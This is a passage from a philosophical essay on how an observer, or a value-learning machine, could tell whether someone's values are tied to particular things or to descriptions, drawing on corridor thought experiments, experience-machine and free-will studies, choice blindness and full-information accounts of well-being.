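| Rigidified | Cell 5 | Cell 4 |

Each question alone leaves two of the three values indistinguishable, but together the two questions separate all three. The contracts that differ only if there is a door work like the indicative question, so they can't separate a de dicto value from a rigidified one either.

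A helper that only needs to know what to do when the door opens can ignore the distinction, since the agent wants to go to cell 5 on both readings. The distinction matters when somebody can change what fits the description. Suppose a builder adds a cell to the right end of the corridor. An agent with a de dicto value will move into the new cell, while an agent that wants the particular cell that was rightmost before the addition will stay where it is.

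### Wording the subjunctive question

Some people will give a combination of answers that isn't in the table. Jamal might say that he'll marry Leila even if the cousin turns out to be prettier, but that if the cousin had been prettier, he would have courted her instead and come to love her. Both answers make sense together, because he loves Leila and also knows how he came to love her.

In his second answer, he predicts what he would have wanted in another life, but the table is about how he ranks the outcomes in that life by the values he has now. The mother in the maternity case can make the same distinction. She may be sure that she would have loved another baby if she had brought him home, and still be glad that it was this one. So the observer should ask the agent in the corridor, "Going by what you want now, which cell would it be best for you to be in if the corridor had been longer?"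 I suspect many people would still give a prediction, so the observer should ask them to explain their answer.

The agent may also be wrong about the actual corridor. If the wall is really a door, a rigidified value has been aimed at cell 5 all along. The agent will still answer "cell 4" to the subjunctive question, because it thinks the corridor ends there. The observer can avoid this problem by adding a supposition: "Suppose the corridor really does end at that wall. Now imagine that the builders had made it longer."

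People can't always tell from the grammar which question they are being asked. "If that wall were a door, which cell would you want?" is subjunctive, but people also use the subjunctive for things they think are unlikely but may turn out to be true. Khoo separates the grammatical forms from the meanings for this reason, and notes that the past tense in a subjunctive needn't refer to the past, as in "If Smith had entered tomorrow, he would have missed it." It is safer to tell the person explicitly what to suppose about the real world and what only to imagine.

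### Determinism here and determinism elsewhere

People respond differently to a discovery about their own world than to the same discovery about another. The best-known experiment, published in 2008 as Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols's "Bringing Moral Responsibility Down to Earth", concerns *determinism*, the view that earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. The theologian R. R. Reno describes the design in *Big Science, Little Consequence*, a column in the magazine First Things. Undergraduates at the University of Utah read a short passage reporting that many eminent scientists had become convinced of determinism. For one group, the passage was about our world, and for the other, it was about "Universe A", an alternative universe much like ours. The students then rated how far they agreed that moral responsibility was impossible.

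Students who read about Universe A agreed much more and were more willing to give up blame. Those who read about our own world mostly still held people responsible.

This looks like the rigidified row of the table. Suppose people use "free choice" the way Jackson thinks they use "water", to refer to whatever human beings in fact do when they make up their minds. If our decisions turn out to have complete causes, then free choices have complete causes. But if our decisions don't have complete causes, as most people believe, then the inhabitants of Universe A are doing something other than choosing freely, and it may not deserve blame. Roskies and Nichols reached a similar conclusion, that in the world we take as actual, we treat people as responsible whether or not determinism is true.

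The experiment is about who deserves blame, though, and the students weren't saying what they wanted. Each of them also answered only one version, so the rigidified pattern appears only when the two groups are compared. Such a design can still tell us something about individuals. Suppose a crowd of corridor agents is split at random into two groups, and 70% of one group answer "cell 5" to the indicative question while 40% of the other give that answer to the subjunctive one. Agents with de dicto values answer "cell 5" to both questions and agents with de re values answer it to neither, so neither kind of agent can produce the gap. If everybody answers according to their values, at least 30% of the crowd must have rigidified values, but the observer can't tell which agents these are without asking the same agent both questions.

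That "if" is the weak point. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, offer a less flattering explanation of such results. They argue that people want to hold others responsible, and change their view of what responsibility requires whenever it is threatened. People can accept that determinism rules out responsibility in Universe A without excusing anyone they know, but accepting the same about our own world would mean letting murderers off.

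In their first study, 106 undergraduates read that humans have free will and can deserve blame. Half then read an argument that our universe is deterministic, and the other half read an argument that it isn't. The researchers then asked everyone whether all human behavior could be the inevitable result of prior causes if people have free will. Of those who had read the argument for determinism, 44.4% said yes, compared with 21.2% of the others. Whether two ideas are consistent shouldn't depend on which argument one has just read. Clark and colleagues concede that the argument may have persuaded some students, but a later study is harder to explain that way. When participants read that moral responsibility could survive without free will, and so no longer needed free will to blame anyone, they became less inclined to find free will compatible with determinism.

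Many participants didn't understand the supposition. In the first study, only 40.7% of the students who read about determinism correctly answered that, according to the argument, the same prior events would always lead to the same decision. Clark and colleagues report that in studies that publish failure rates for such checks, between 10% and 60% of participants fail.

Others understand the supposition but refuse to entertain it. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) describes an experiment by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues about a supercomputer that predicts, decades in advance, that a man named Jeremy will rob a bank. In the pilot study, some participants said the story was impossible because Jeremy must have free will. The researchers therefore let people register this objection before asking them to imagine the computer anyway. With that change,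 83% judged Jeremy blameworthy. An observer in the corridor could likewise let an agent object that the wall is solid, then ask it to suppose otherwise.

Wording also matters a great deal. When Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked in the abstract whether anyone in a deterministic universe could be fully responsible, 86% of participants said no. When they asked about Bill, who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, 72% said that he was fully responsible. Inarimori and colleagues cite evidence against the seemingly obvious explanation, that people are angry at Bill. Patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion also hold people like Bill responsible, and a meta-analysis of 30 studies found only a small effect of emotion.

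It is unclear whether the students' answers reveal a view they already had. The reversal between abstract and concrete questions has held up in many replications, so people aren't answering at random, but they could still be making up their answers on the spot if most of them do it in the same way. Inarimori and colleagues leave open whether people have one settled intuition about free will, two that conflict, or none. The observer in the corridor should therefore ask each question in several forms, abstract and concrete, and in both orders. Clark and colleagues found that the order in which 356 students read about free will and determinism changed their judgment of whether the two were compatible, but only when the example was a robbery and not when it was a plate of pasta.

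### Finding out that your life is a simulation

Experiments with the *experience machine* come closer to testing values, because participants choose a life. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

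Refusing Nozick's experience machine doesn't show whether people value reality de dicto. They may want a life in contact with reality, whichever life that is (de dicto), or they may be attached to the life they have, with these friends and this job, whatever it turns out to be (de re). Before any discovery, people believe the life they have is the real one, so they will refuse the machine in either case.

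*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) returns to a reversed version of the experience machine case that De Brigard first tested in 2010. Participants imagined being told that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake, because somebody else should have been connected. They could go back to their real life, or stay connected and have the memory of the conversation removed. In our terms, this is an indicative question about a discovery. It distinguishes the two motives because someone who wants contact with reality should leave, while someone attached to the life they have been living should stay.

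De Brigard varied what participants heard about the life outside:

- When they heard nothing about it, a little under half chose to stay connected.
- When they heard that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten stayed.
- When they heard that in reality they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, about half stayed.

The prison answers show that comfort matters. In the Monaco case, someone who cares about reality should leave, and so should someone who cares about pleasure and believes what they are told about the millions, but half of the participants chose to stay.

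One explanation is that they have a de re value for their present life. De Brigard prefers *status quo bias*, a tendency to favor what one has because one already has it, and he also mentions risk aversion. A de re value and status quo bias are very hard to tell apart, since both lead people to stick with what is familiar. Critics of the experiment have added that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. I think this is the most natural explanation for many of the answers, and it would make the attachment de re. But that depends on what participants imagine. If nobody else in the machine is conscious, the friends never existed, and this is a case of elimination.

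Bias pushes people only toward staying, so "leave" is the more informative answer. Suppose 95% of people who are attached to their present life say they would stay, and 40% of people who want contact with reality say the same out of inertia. An observer who starts with even odds and hears "stay" should think attachment only about 2.4 times as likely as a desire for reality (0.95 ÷ 0.4). If the observer hears "leave", a desire for reality is 12 times as likely as attachment (0.6 ÷ 0.05). Similarly, in the corridor, an observer learns more from an agent that says it would walk through the door than from one that says it would stay put.

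Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether by asking about a stranger. In his scenario, Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and must now choose one for good. Life in the machine is more pleasant. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% of the 82 participants thought the machine was the best choice for Boris himself, whereas most people choose reality for themselves in Nozick's original case.

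Weijers's scenario works well as a test of whether reality matters more than pleasure. It can't show whether people value their lives de re, because removing the status quo also removed the particular life that such a value would be about. Boris has no single life that he has been living, and the participants have no attachment to either of his. Weijers also asked what would be best for Boris, which people may answer differently from a question about what they want.

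A better test would keep the attachment and reverse the default. *Reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a way to counter status quo bias by presenting the proposed change as if it were already the status quo. Suppose the technicians disconnected you by accident last week, and you have been living outside the machine ever since. Do you want to go back to your old life in the machine? You will stay outside if you only dislike change, but you will ask to go back if you are attached to the people and places you knew. The equivalent in the corridor is to suppose that somebody carried the agent through the door to cell 5 while it slept, and ask whether it wants to return to cell 4.

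People may also fail to imagine what the experimenter describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this and status quo bias as separate objections to Nozick's argument. Participants might worry that the machine will break down or that their families need them, even if the story rules this out. In De Brigard's version, they might suspect that the technicians are lying about Monaco, which would give even someone who values reality a reason to stay in the machine.

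### Answers that commit nobody to anything

None of De Brigard's participants actually stood to lose their friends. According to First Things, Roskies and Nichols similarly suggest of their own results that people easily accept that responsibility is an illusion in an imaginary universe, but are more careful when the consequences are real. But both their groups only answered a questionnaire, so the difference between the groups can't measure the gap between saying something and doing it.

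In the corridor, Jamal's answer could be wrong in either direction. To sound decent, he may tell the observer that he would stay with Leila, and then leave her when he meets someone prettier. Or he may say that he is only after status, to sound hard-headed, and then find that he can't bear to leave. If a choice with real stakes is available, such as one of the two contracts, the observer can compare it with the answer. When they disagree, the choice is usually better evidence of what Jamal wants in that case, because he will have to live with the result.

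Jamal might also sincerely answer the wrong question. He may take "Which would you choose?" as a request for a prediction, and predict that laziness or fear would make him stay even though he thinks he ought to go. Asking "Which do you want to happen?" gets closer to what he values, but his later choice can't prove that answer wrong, as it could a prediction.

### What a machine would have to ask

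A machine that learns values could ask these questions itself. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which requests demonstrations about features it names, could approximate the indicative question. It could tell the person that the right-hand wall may be a door and ask them to show where they want to go if it is. But it can't ask the subjunctive question with a demonstration. The person can't act in a corridor that only might have existed, and if the robot builds a longer corridor, the person will be standing in an actual long corridor. The robot would have to ask in words, or with pictures of imagined outcomes, and say which facts about the real corridor to hold fixed.

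The machine would also need a way to represent the answer. An ordinary reward function depends only on the state *w*, but a rigidified value depends on both *v* and *w*, because its ranking of the cells in a longer corridor depends on whether that corridor is the actual one. If the machine records both answers as preferences between cell 4 and cell 5 in a five-cell corridor, a person with a rigidified value will seem to contradict themselves. A learner that allows for mistakes would probably treat the apparent contradiction as noise and conclude that the person hardly cares which cell they are in, when they care a great deal in both cases.

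Once the machine keeps track of both arguments, it can choose its questions efficiently. Suppose it gives credence 0.5 to the de re reading, 0.3 to the de dicto reading and 0.2 to the rigidified one, and the person answers reliably. The indicative question splits these hypotheses 50–50, so its answer gives one *bit* of information, the same as a fair coin toss. The subjunctive question splits them 70–30 and gives about 0.88 bits, so the machine should ask the indicative question first. If the answer is "cell 4", only the de re reading is left and the machine can stop. If it is "cell 5", the machine asks the subjunctive question to separate the other two. On average it needs 1.5 questions.

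The determinism experiments show that people aren't that reliable, so a real machine would have to ask its questions again in different words. It would also have to allow for the fourth combination of answers, which would identify people who had predicted how they would feel in another life. Thinking of the right edge case is harder, because a machine that hasn't come up with the door can ask only about mismatches in general.

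### Discoveries that nobody can describe yet

The observer can describe the door in words the agent already understands, but for some discoveries those words don't exist yet. Nobody in 1700 could have asked someone who loved warm fires what they would want if heat turned out to be kinetic energy, at least not in those terms, because there was no concept of energy.

Chalmers's theory seems to promise a way around this. He thinks an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from a limited set of basic truths. His main candidate for this set consists of all the truths of microphysics and conscious experience, a statement that there is nothing else, and a marker for the reasoner's own location. If he is right, someone given the full description of a world could in principle work out what "heat" would refer to there without further evidence.

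Even if this is correct, the ideal reasoner would know what fits the description "heat" in each world, but the observer also needs to know whether the person wants whatever fits that description or the particular stuff in their fireplace. The person in 1700 is also not an ideal reasoner, and would first have to learn the language of microphysics, which would require making much of the discovery that the question was supposed to come before.

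Often a placeholder will do instead. Putnam's "XYZ" stands for a chemical formula that he never wrote out, yet people can easily say whether XYZ would be water. Similarly, the observer could have asked, "Suppose the heat in your fire turns out to consist of something else, which you have no name for yet. Do you still want that?" The person needs to know only that it is the same stuff they have enjoyed all along and that it isn't basic. The question requires no physics, and it separates a de re value from a strict de dicto value for heat as a basic quality.

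Placeholders fail when the answer depends on what the new thing is like. Someone might say they would go on loving a friend "whatever the friend turned out to be made of", with flesh and blood in mind, and be much less sure on hearing that the friend is a recording. Their earlier answer was understandable, because they didn't know "whatever" would have to include recordings.

Philosophers disagree about what such a person is doing when they revise their answer. Jackson holds that a judgment about a purely hypothetical case is part of the word's meaning, so changing the judgment changes the meaning. He allows that a word's present meaning may be too indefinite to settle some hard cases, and that people may then have good practical reasons to adopt a new meaning. Robert Stalnaker uses the same two-dimensional tables, but he thinks they record a person's partial and possibly mistaken understanding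 of what their words stand for, rather than a hidden rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves him free to draw up different tables for different purposes.

An observer who follows Jackson will give more weight to the first answer about the friend, as a report of what the person meant at the time. An observer who follows Stalnaker will be more willing to treat the revised answer as a correction, since the person now understands better what they were talking about. The observer can wait until the person has the concepts to understand the question properly, but by then the person will have lived through the discovery, which may have changed what they want.

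## What later choices and reflective endorsement show about the earlier value

Suppose someone opens the door in the corridor, and the agent looks through it and walks to cell 5. Two explanations fit this behavior. The agent may have wanted the rightmost cell all along, in which case it *interpreted* the value it already had by applying it to a corridor it had never imagined. Or it may have wanted cell 4 until the door opened and then come to want something else, in which case it *changed* its value.

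An agent that stays in cell 4 is no easier to interpret. It may have wanted that cell from the start, or it may have wanted the right end, learned that it had never been there, and decided that it liked where it was. Similarly, if Jamal leaves Leila on learning that her cousin is prettier, he may never have loved her, or he may have loved her and stopped.

Watching many agents doesn't help much, because different combinations of starting values and rates of change can produce the same behavior. Say that 70% of the agents walk to cell 5, and that every agent with a de dicto value does so. It could be that 70% had de dicto values and nobody changed, or that 40% had them and half of the other 60% changed, since 40 + 30 is also 70. The same problem arises when inferring rewards, since different combinations of planner and reward can also produce the same behavior.

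### A theory of growing awareness

To infer the earlier value from the later choice, an observer needs an assumption about what stays the same when a person discovers something new. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, supply one. They start with the acts a person can perform and the consequences she knows about. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two.

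At each stage, the person maximizes expected utility. Two axioms connect her preferences before and after the discovery:

- *Invariant risk preferences*: she ranks lotteries over familiar consequences as she did before. If Columbus preferred a 90% chance of reaching India and a 10% chance of drowning to turning back, he should still prefer it after he learns that there may be a continent in the way.
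- *Awareness consistency*: she keeps her preferences between acts that differ only in states she already thought possible.

A new possibility therefore takes probability from the old states in proportion to how likely they were. If a woman thought one state 60% likely and another 40%, and now gives 10% to something new, the old states get 54% and 36%. The first is still 1.5 times as likely as the second. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules states out and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so Karni and Vierø call the opposite process *reverse Bayesianism*. Their theory doesn't determine how likely the new state should be or how much a new consequence is worth.

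In the corridor, that second gap leaves the agent's choice open. If the consequences are cells, the agent's utilities for cells 1 to 4 were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Invariant risk preferences requires the agent to keep its ranking of those four cells and of lotteries over them, but cell 5 can have any utility. The agent stays put if cell 5 is worth 0 and walks through the door if it is worth 2, and it obeys the axiom in both cases.

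A purely de dicto agent breaks the axiom because it used to prefer cell 4 to cell 3 and is now indifferent, since neither cell is now the right end. The theorist would therefore record a change of preference in an agent that has wanted the same thing throughout. If the consequences are instead described as "at the right end" and "elsewhere", the de dicto agent satisfies the axiom, because it still prefers the right end, and the de re agent breaks it, because it now prefers to be elsewhere.

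| Description of the old prize | De re agent | De dicto agent |
|---|---|---|
| "In cell 4" | Obeys the axiom | Breaks it |
| "At the right end" | Breaks it | Obeys it |
| "In cell 4, at the right end" | Obeys it | Obeys it |

Under the fullest description, "in cell 4, with another cell to the right" is a new consequence. The axiom doesn't cover new consequences, so both agents obey it. An observer who measures credences with bets must also choose whether to treat "this cell" or "the end cell" as the constant prize. Offering the agent the same lotteries before and after the discovery would test the axiom for familiar prizes. But nobody could offer cell 5 to an agent that had never thought of it, so we can only assume that its later choice reveals its earlier value.

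The axiom is also redundant, a result that *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) credits to Dominiak and Tserenjigmid. By awareness consistency, the person ranks two prizes as before if she would receive them only in the old states. The theory also assumes *monotonicity*, which means that she ranks prizes the same way in every state she thinks possible, so her ranking in the old states also holds in the new ones. Dropping the axiom therefore doesn't remove the assumption behind it. A de dicto agent prefers cell 4 to cell 3 only if there is no door, so when the prizes are cells, monotonicity excludes it from the theory at the outset.

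Karni and colleagues extend the theory to discoveries that rule out old states, such as the Michelson–Morley experiment, which gave strong evidence against an aether filling empty space. Their revised axiom constrains preferences only about states that the person thinks possible both before and after the discovery. Once the door is open, no state of the corridor qualifies, because the agent had considered only corridors without a door and now knows that it isn't in one.

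They also give an example in which a choice reverses while the value stays the same. An injured athlete believes that a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month and that he has no chance without it. Then he learns that the drug is addictive, would keep him out next month and might end his career. If he took the drug before and refuses it now, he still wants to compete.

The timing of a choice can help separate interpretation from change. Karni and colleagues suggest measuring a person's odds immediately after a discovery and again after a delay, to find out which beliefs the discovery alters at once. An observer could do the same with values. If Jamal asks for the ring back within the hour, before he has spoken to the cousin, he has hardly had time to fall in love with her, whereas he would have had time if he left after a year of dinners with her. But the news might end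 a weak attachment immediately, and a man who only ever wanted status might need a year to find the courage to leave.

### When the ancestors are gone

Later choices are harder still to interpret when the old value has lost its object. In a forum discussion about AI and human concepts, one participant imagined a belief system that justifies almost everything by its effect on the happiness of one's ancestors, who are supposedly still around to be happy or sad. A woman who holds it and then learns that no ancestors survive could respond in four ways:

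- She gives up the values she had justified by her ancestors and pursues the few others she has.
- She goes on valuing the same things, without the ancestors.
- She goes on valuing the same things for the sake of "making ancestors happy" in some more abstract sense, which doesn't require the ancestors to exist.
- She keeps most of her values but revises those that ancestor worship had distorted.

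Suppose she had kept a shrine, cooked the family's old recipes and looked after her cousins. If she gives all this up, she probably wanted whatever would please her ancestors, though grief could have the same effect on someone who had loved the shrine for its own sake. If she carries on unchanged, she may have valued the recipes and the cousins de re and mentioned the ancestors because it was the respectable reason to give. Or she may have cared only about the ancestors at first and come to enjoy cooking after forty years of it. If she adopts the abstract version, "what they would have wanted", she may have always meant that, or she may have thought of the phrase last week to soften a loss. If she revises only some of her values, the ancestors may have been her real reason for those and a pretext for the rest, or she may have adapted to some losses better than to others.

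Another participant saw no crisis here, because a person can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, and can keep wanting this after she stops believing in them. That is true of the de dicto value, which has nothing to apply to, but it doesn't settle what to do with the shrine.

An event from before the discovery could reveal more than any of the four responses. Perhaps a medium once told the woman that her grandfather hated incense, and she believed it. If she stopped burning incense that day, she had been burning it for him. If she kept burning it, she probably liked it herself.

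### Endorsement as evidence

An observer can also ask people what they think of their choices afterwards. *Reflective endorsement* is a person's approval of a value after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. Approval of cell 5, for example, might be evidence of what the person valued before, or it might itself settle what the value is.

Later endorsement is weaker evidence of a de dicto value the more often people come to approve of wherever they have ended up. Suppose agents with a de dicto value endorse cell 5 with probability 0.8, and agents with a de re value endorse it with probability 0.6 because many of them adapt. An observer who starts with even odds and hears one endorsement should assign the de dicto reading a probability of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If only one in ten de re agents adapted and endorsed it, the probability would be about 89%. Asking the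 same agent again adds no evidence if an agent that has adapted always gives the same answer.

The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, but experiments on *choice blindness* show that people can readily defend a position they didn't take. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of 15 rounds used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they hadn't made.

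The effect has held up in other settings. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computer version of the task, run in Singapore, in which participants typed their reasons. They noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no support for the idea that participants miss swaps because they tend to go along with social demands.

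Moral opinions are closer to the values at issue here. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that this should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed.

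Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers, either on the spot or when the experimenters questioned them afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

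Wu found even lower detection among people choosing the better of two answers from a language model, a job that AI companies rely on. Fifty participants noticed 9% of 200 swaps. One participant preferred an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by reference to the planet Venus. When Wu's software swapped in the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Because the swaps came after the choices, the experiment casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their choices.

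How often people notice that their answers were altered varies a lot with the procedure. Participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* corrected 61% of altered answers, but 72% of participants missed at least one of three. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of false reports of their political attitudes in one experiment and 41% in another. The researchers suggest that plausibility may explain the gap. The first experiment used a magic trick to change answers on a paper survey, which nobody would suspect, so participants may have reasoned that they had written the answers and must therefore hold the views. An agent that finds itself in cell 5 could similarly reason that because it walked there, it must have wanted the right end all along.

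Defending a choice can also change later preferences. Wu cites studies in which participants later favored faces they mistakenly believed they had chosen, and others in which reversing participants' political answers shifted how they intended to vote. In the Singapore experiment, though, the shift lasted minutes and had disappeared when researchers retested participants days or weeks later.

People may also remember more than their explanations suggest. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 participants to rate 20 faces on a 10-point scale, then showed them three of their ratings, each changed by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the original ones, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of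 trials. An observer might therefore learn more by telling the agent that people often misremember what they wanted and asking about the time before the door than by asking it to justify being in cell 5.

We can't tell from these experiments how often people misreport a value after a discovery, because someone who doesn't notice that a photograph was swapped would still notice if his wife were replaced. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on explaining the internal states of language models, points out that the experimenters could identify a false report because they had an independent record of the original choice. In the corridor, the agent's choices before the discovery fit both readings, so they can't show that a later report is false, though a contract the agent signed in advance could.

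### Can endorsement settle what the value was?

Reflective endorsement may not settle what a person valued earlier. If it did, whatever the person approved of on reflection would be the value, and there would be no chance of a false report. Arbital's article on rescuing the utility function gives a good reason for doubt. In it, Yudkowsky describes three agents that might learn that heat is the motion of particles. The first loves warmth and doesn't know how to feel about particles. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth. The third feels about moving particles the way the first felt about warmth.

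The confused agent wants to resolve its confusion, and it could do so by becoming either of the other two. The second agent doesn't value warmth and doesn't want to, while the third values it and is content to, so each endorses its own values. If later endorsement determined what the confused agent had valued, then whether it had valued the heat in its fireplace would depend on which agent it later became.

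Yudkowsky thinks it should become the third. He argues that "There is really no such thing as heat," which sounds like a finding of physics, contains the value judgment that heat can matter only if it isn't made of anything. Our feelings attach to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth is basic, and we had no right to expect the universe to match this picture at its lowest level. Anyone who insists on a match will be disappointed and may end up valuing nothing. The third agent also keeps its everyday judgments, such as preferring a warm summer to a cold winter.

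He admits that coherence alone doesn't favor the third agent, since the second is equally coherent. He appeals to the intuitions of people who are still confused, and hopes they will find one way out of the confusion more attractive than the other. His reasons favor moving particles whether the person had loved the stuff in the fire or warmth as a basic quality.

People can't rewrite their feelings the way the second agent did. Someone who decides heat is worthless still has the old feelings, and Yudkowsky notes that such a person may "snap out of it". So what people endorse on a given day may be a theory about their values that they will later drop while keeping the values.

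He also suggests imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to be upset about it, then asking what you would have grown up valuing. This works well for heat, because a child who knows physics sits by the same fires as one who doesn't, but it works badly in the corridor. An agent that had always known about the door might have settled in cell 5 and grown attached to it, so following the test could lead a de re agent to leave the only cell it has ever cared about. Similarly, a mother who had known about a mix-up in the maternity ward from the first day would have raised a different child.

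Some values rest on a mistaken theory as well as a feeling. Yudkowsky imagines people who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and concluded that the fluid was what mattered. When they learned that no such fluid exists, they could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, or give up on warmth. He prefers a third option, to "rewind" past the theory to the feeling that came before it. Believers who equate goodness with God's will and then lose their faith can likewise look for the closest thing to a God, despair, or go back to the feelings that had drawn them to the theory. Yudkowsky thinks each response is consistent on its own terms, but that a confused person might reasonably find the last most appealing.

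Rewinding would work for the woman with the shrine if she had cared for her cousins before anyone told her about ancestors, but it can also remove too much. Yudkowsky observes that Christian theology helped to create opposition to slavery, so people who don't share the theology would lose something precious if they discarded every moral belief that grew out of it. He doesn't settle which theories to keep. One proposal is to let somebody look at the results and reject any that horrify them, but he notes that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people thought little of a glorious death in battle, so their verdict could conflict with ours even if both were sincere.

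### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers give informed approval even more authority. On *full-information accounts*, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew, and could vividly imagine, everything that bears on your choice. A case from *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) shows the appeal. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but the marriage would do her no good because, unknown to her, they are incompatible.

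These accounts are about what is good for a person, so their supporters can agree that she used to want something else. They are still relevant to the two roles of endorsement because of an objection by the philosopher David Enoch. A reader quotes it in the comments on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate on LessWrong. We check a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the correct time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, there would be no point in checking the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to inform people and let them think if their verdict is evidence of something independent, such as a value they already had. If the verdict itself creates the value, it is unclear why a well-informed verdict should count for more.

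Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. As Gwern reconstructs the argument, some knowledge about a life comes only from living it, so the informed self would have to live every life being compared. If it remembered the earlier lives, it would bring to each new one memories that the real person wouldn't have, and it might experience that life differently. If it forgot each life before starting the next, its judgments from inside the different lives could contradict one another.

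Gwern replies that this objection only rules out an infallible judge, and that no method of making moral decisions is infallible. A commenter adds that some lives are easy to compare. For example, we don't have to try both a day with a good book and a day of beatings from angry baboons to know that the first is better.

Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her paper. First, you may not care what your informed self wants. That self may need empathy you lack to understand how blunt remarks hurt people. You might then care no more about its advice than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of a chocolate-obsessed version of himself. Second, the informed self may not be a coherent person. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" would have to be so changeable that they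 had no personality of their own with which to prefer either.

Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that her objections apply only to accounts that require complete information, not to those based on what people would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing.

That more modest standard is enough for the corridor, where the agent can inspect both cells in a minute, but it helps less with Jamal. To fully appreciate what marriage to the cousin would be like, he might have to imagine loving her, and if he did so vividly enough, he might come to love her. The information would then have created the attachment the observer was hoping to detect.

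### Many routes to the same verdict

People who learn the same facts may end up with different values, depending on which facts they learn first. Suppose Jamal will learn that the cousin is prettier than Leila, and that Leila once turned down a job abroad to stay near him. If he hears about the job first, he may become so attached to Leila that he doesn't care about the cousin's looks. If he hears about the cousin first, he may marry her before he learns about the job, and then only feel sorry. Either way, he eventually knows both facts and approves of his marriage. In the experiments on free will and determinism, order also changed students' judgments about a robbery.

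The best reply in defense of reflection is that an observer can ask for the agent's verdict many times, varying the order of the facts, the person who presents them, and whether the agent considers them in cell 4 or cell 5. If the agent endorses cell 5 every time, the endorsement is unlikely to be an accident of one conversation. Suppose that half of all de dicto agents would endorse cell 5 in all ten of ten such variations, but only one in twenty de re agents would, because most de re agents adapt in some variations and not in others. For an observer who starts at even odds, unanimous endorsement would then make the de dicto reading ten times as likely as the de re one, a probability of about 91%.

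The improvement depends on the routes differing in ways that affect the agents' verdicts. If the same 60% of de re agents adapt on every route, and the same 80% of de dicto agents always endorse cell 5, ten endorsements still leave the observer at 57%. A real person also can't take ten separate routes, because she remembers the first when she starts the second. The observer could instead randomly assign similar people to different routes, which would show how much the route matters in general, but not what any one of them had valued. If their verdicts depend mostly on the route, reflection is probably forming their values, and there may have been no definite earlier value to find.

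Reaching the same endorsement by different routes is also weak evidence about the earlier value when the discovery changes almost everyone in the same way. A mother who learns that the hospital sent her home with the wrong baby may come to love both children, whatever order she hears the facts in and whoever tells her. Her endorsement would be stable, and a helper should act on it, but it wouldn't show whether she had valued the child she was raising or whichever child she gave birth to. The observer would need evidence from before she heard the news, such as what she said about her child and how she worded it.

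## What the words people use for their values can show

Before the hospital called, the mother would have said she wanted her child to be happy. "Her child" can mean the child she is raising or the child she gave birth to. She had no reason to specify, because she thought they were the same child.

Quine pointed out that even a simple report of a want can have two readings. "He wants a sloop" can mean that he wants a particular boat, perhaps one he has seen in the harbor. It can also mean that he wants what Quine called relief from slooplessness, in which case any decent sloop will do. One standard test is to ask "Which one?" Only a man who wants a particular boat can answer. The substitution test works too. If the particular boat he wants once belonged to a smuggler, then he wants the smuggler's old boat, whether or not he knows its history.

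Neither test works on Jamal, who thinks Leila is the prettiest girl in the county. If the observer asks which girl he wants to marry, he answers "Leila" whether he loves her or wants the prettiest girl. He also agrees both that he wants to marry Leila and that he wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county, so swapping these phrases changes nothing. Asking "Which one?" works for the sloop because someone who wants any sloop has no particular boat in mind. But someone with a de dicto value often has a particular thing in mind, the one he believes fits the description.

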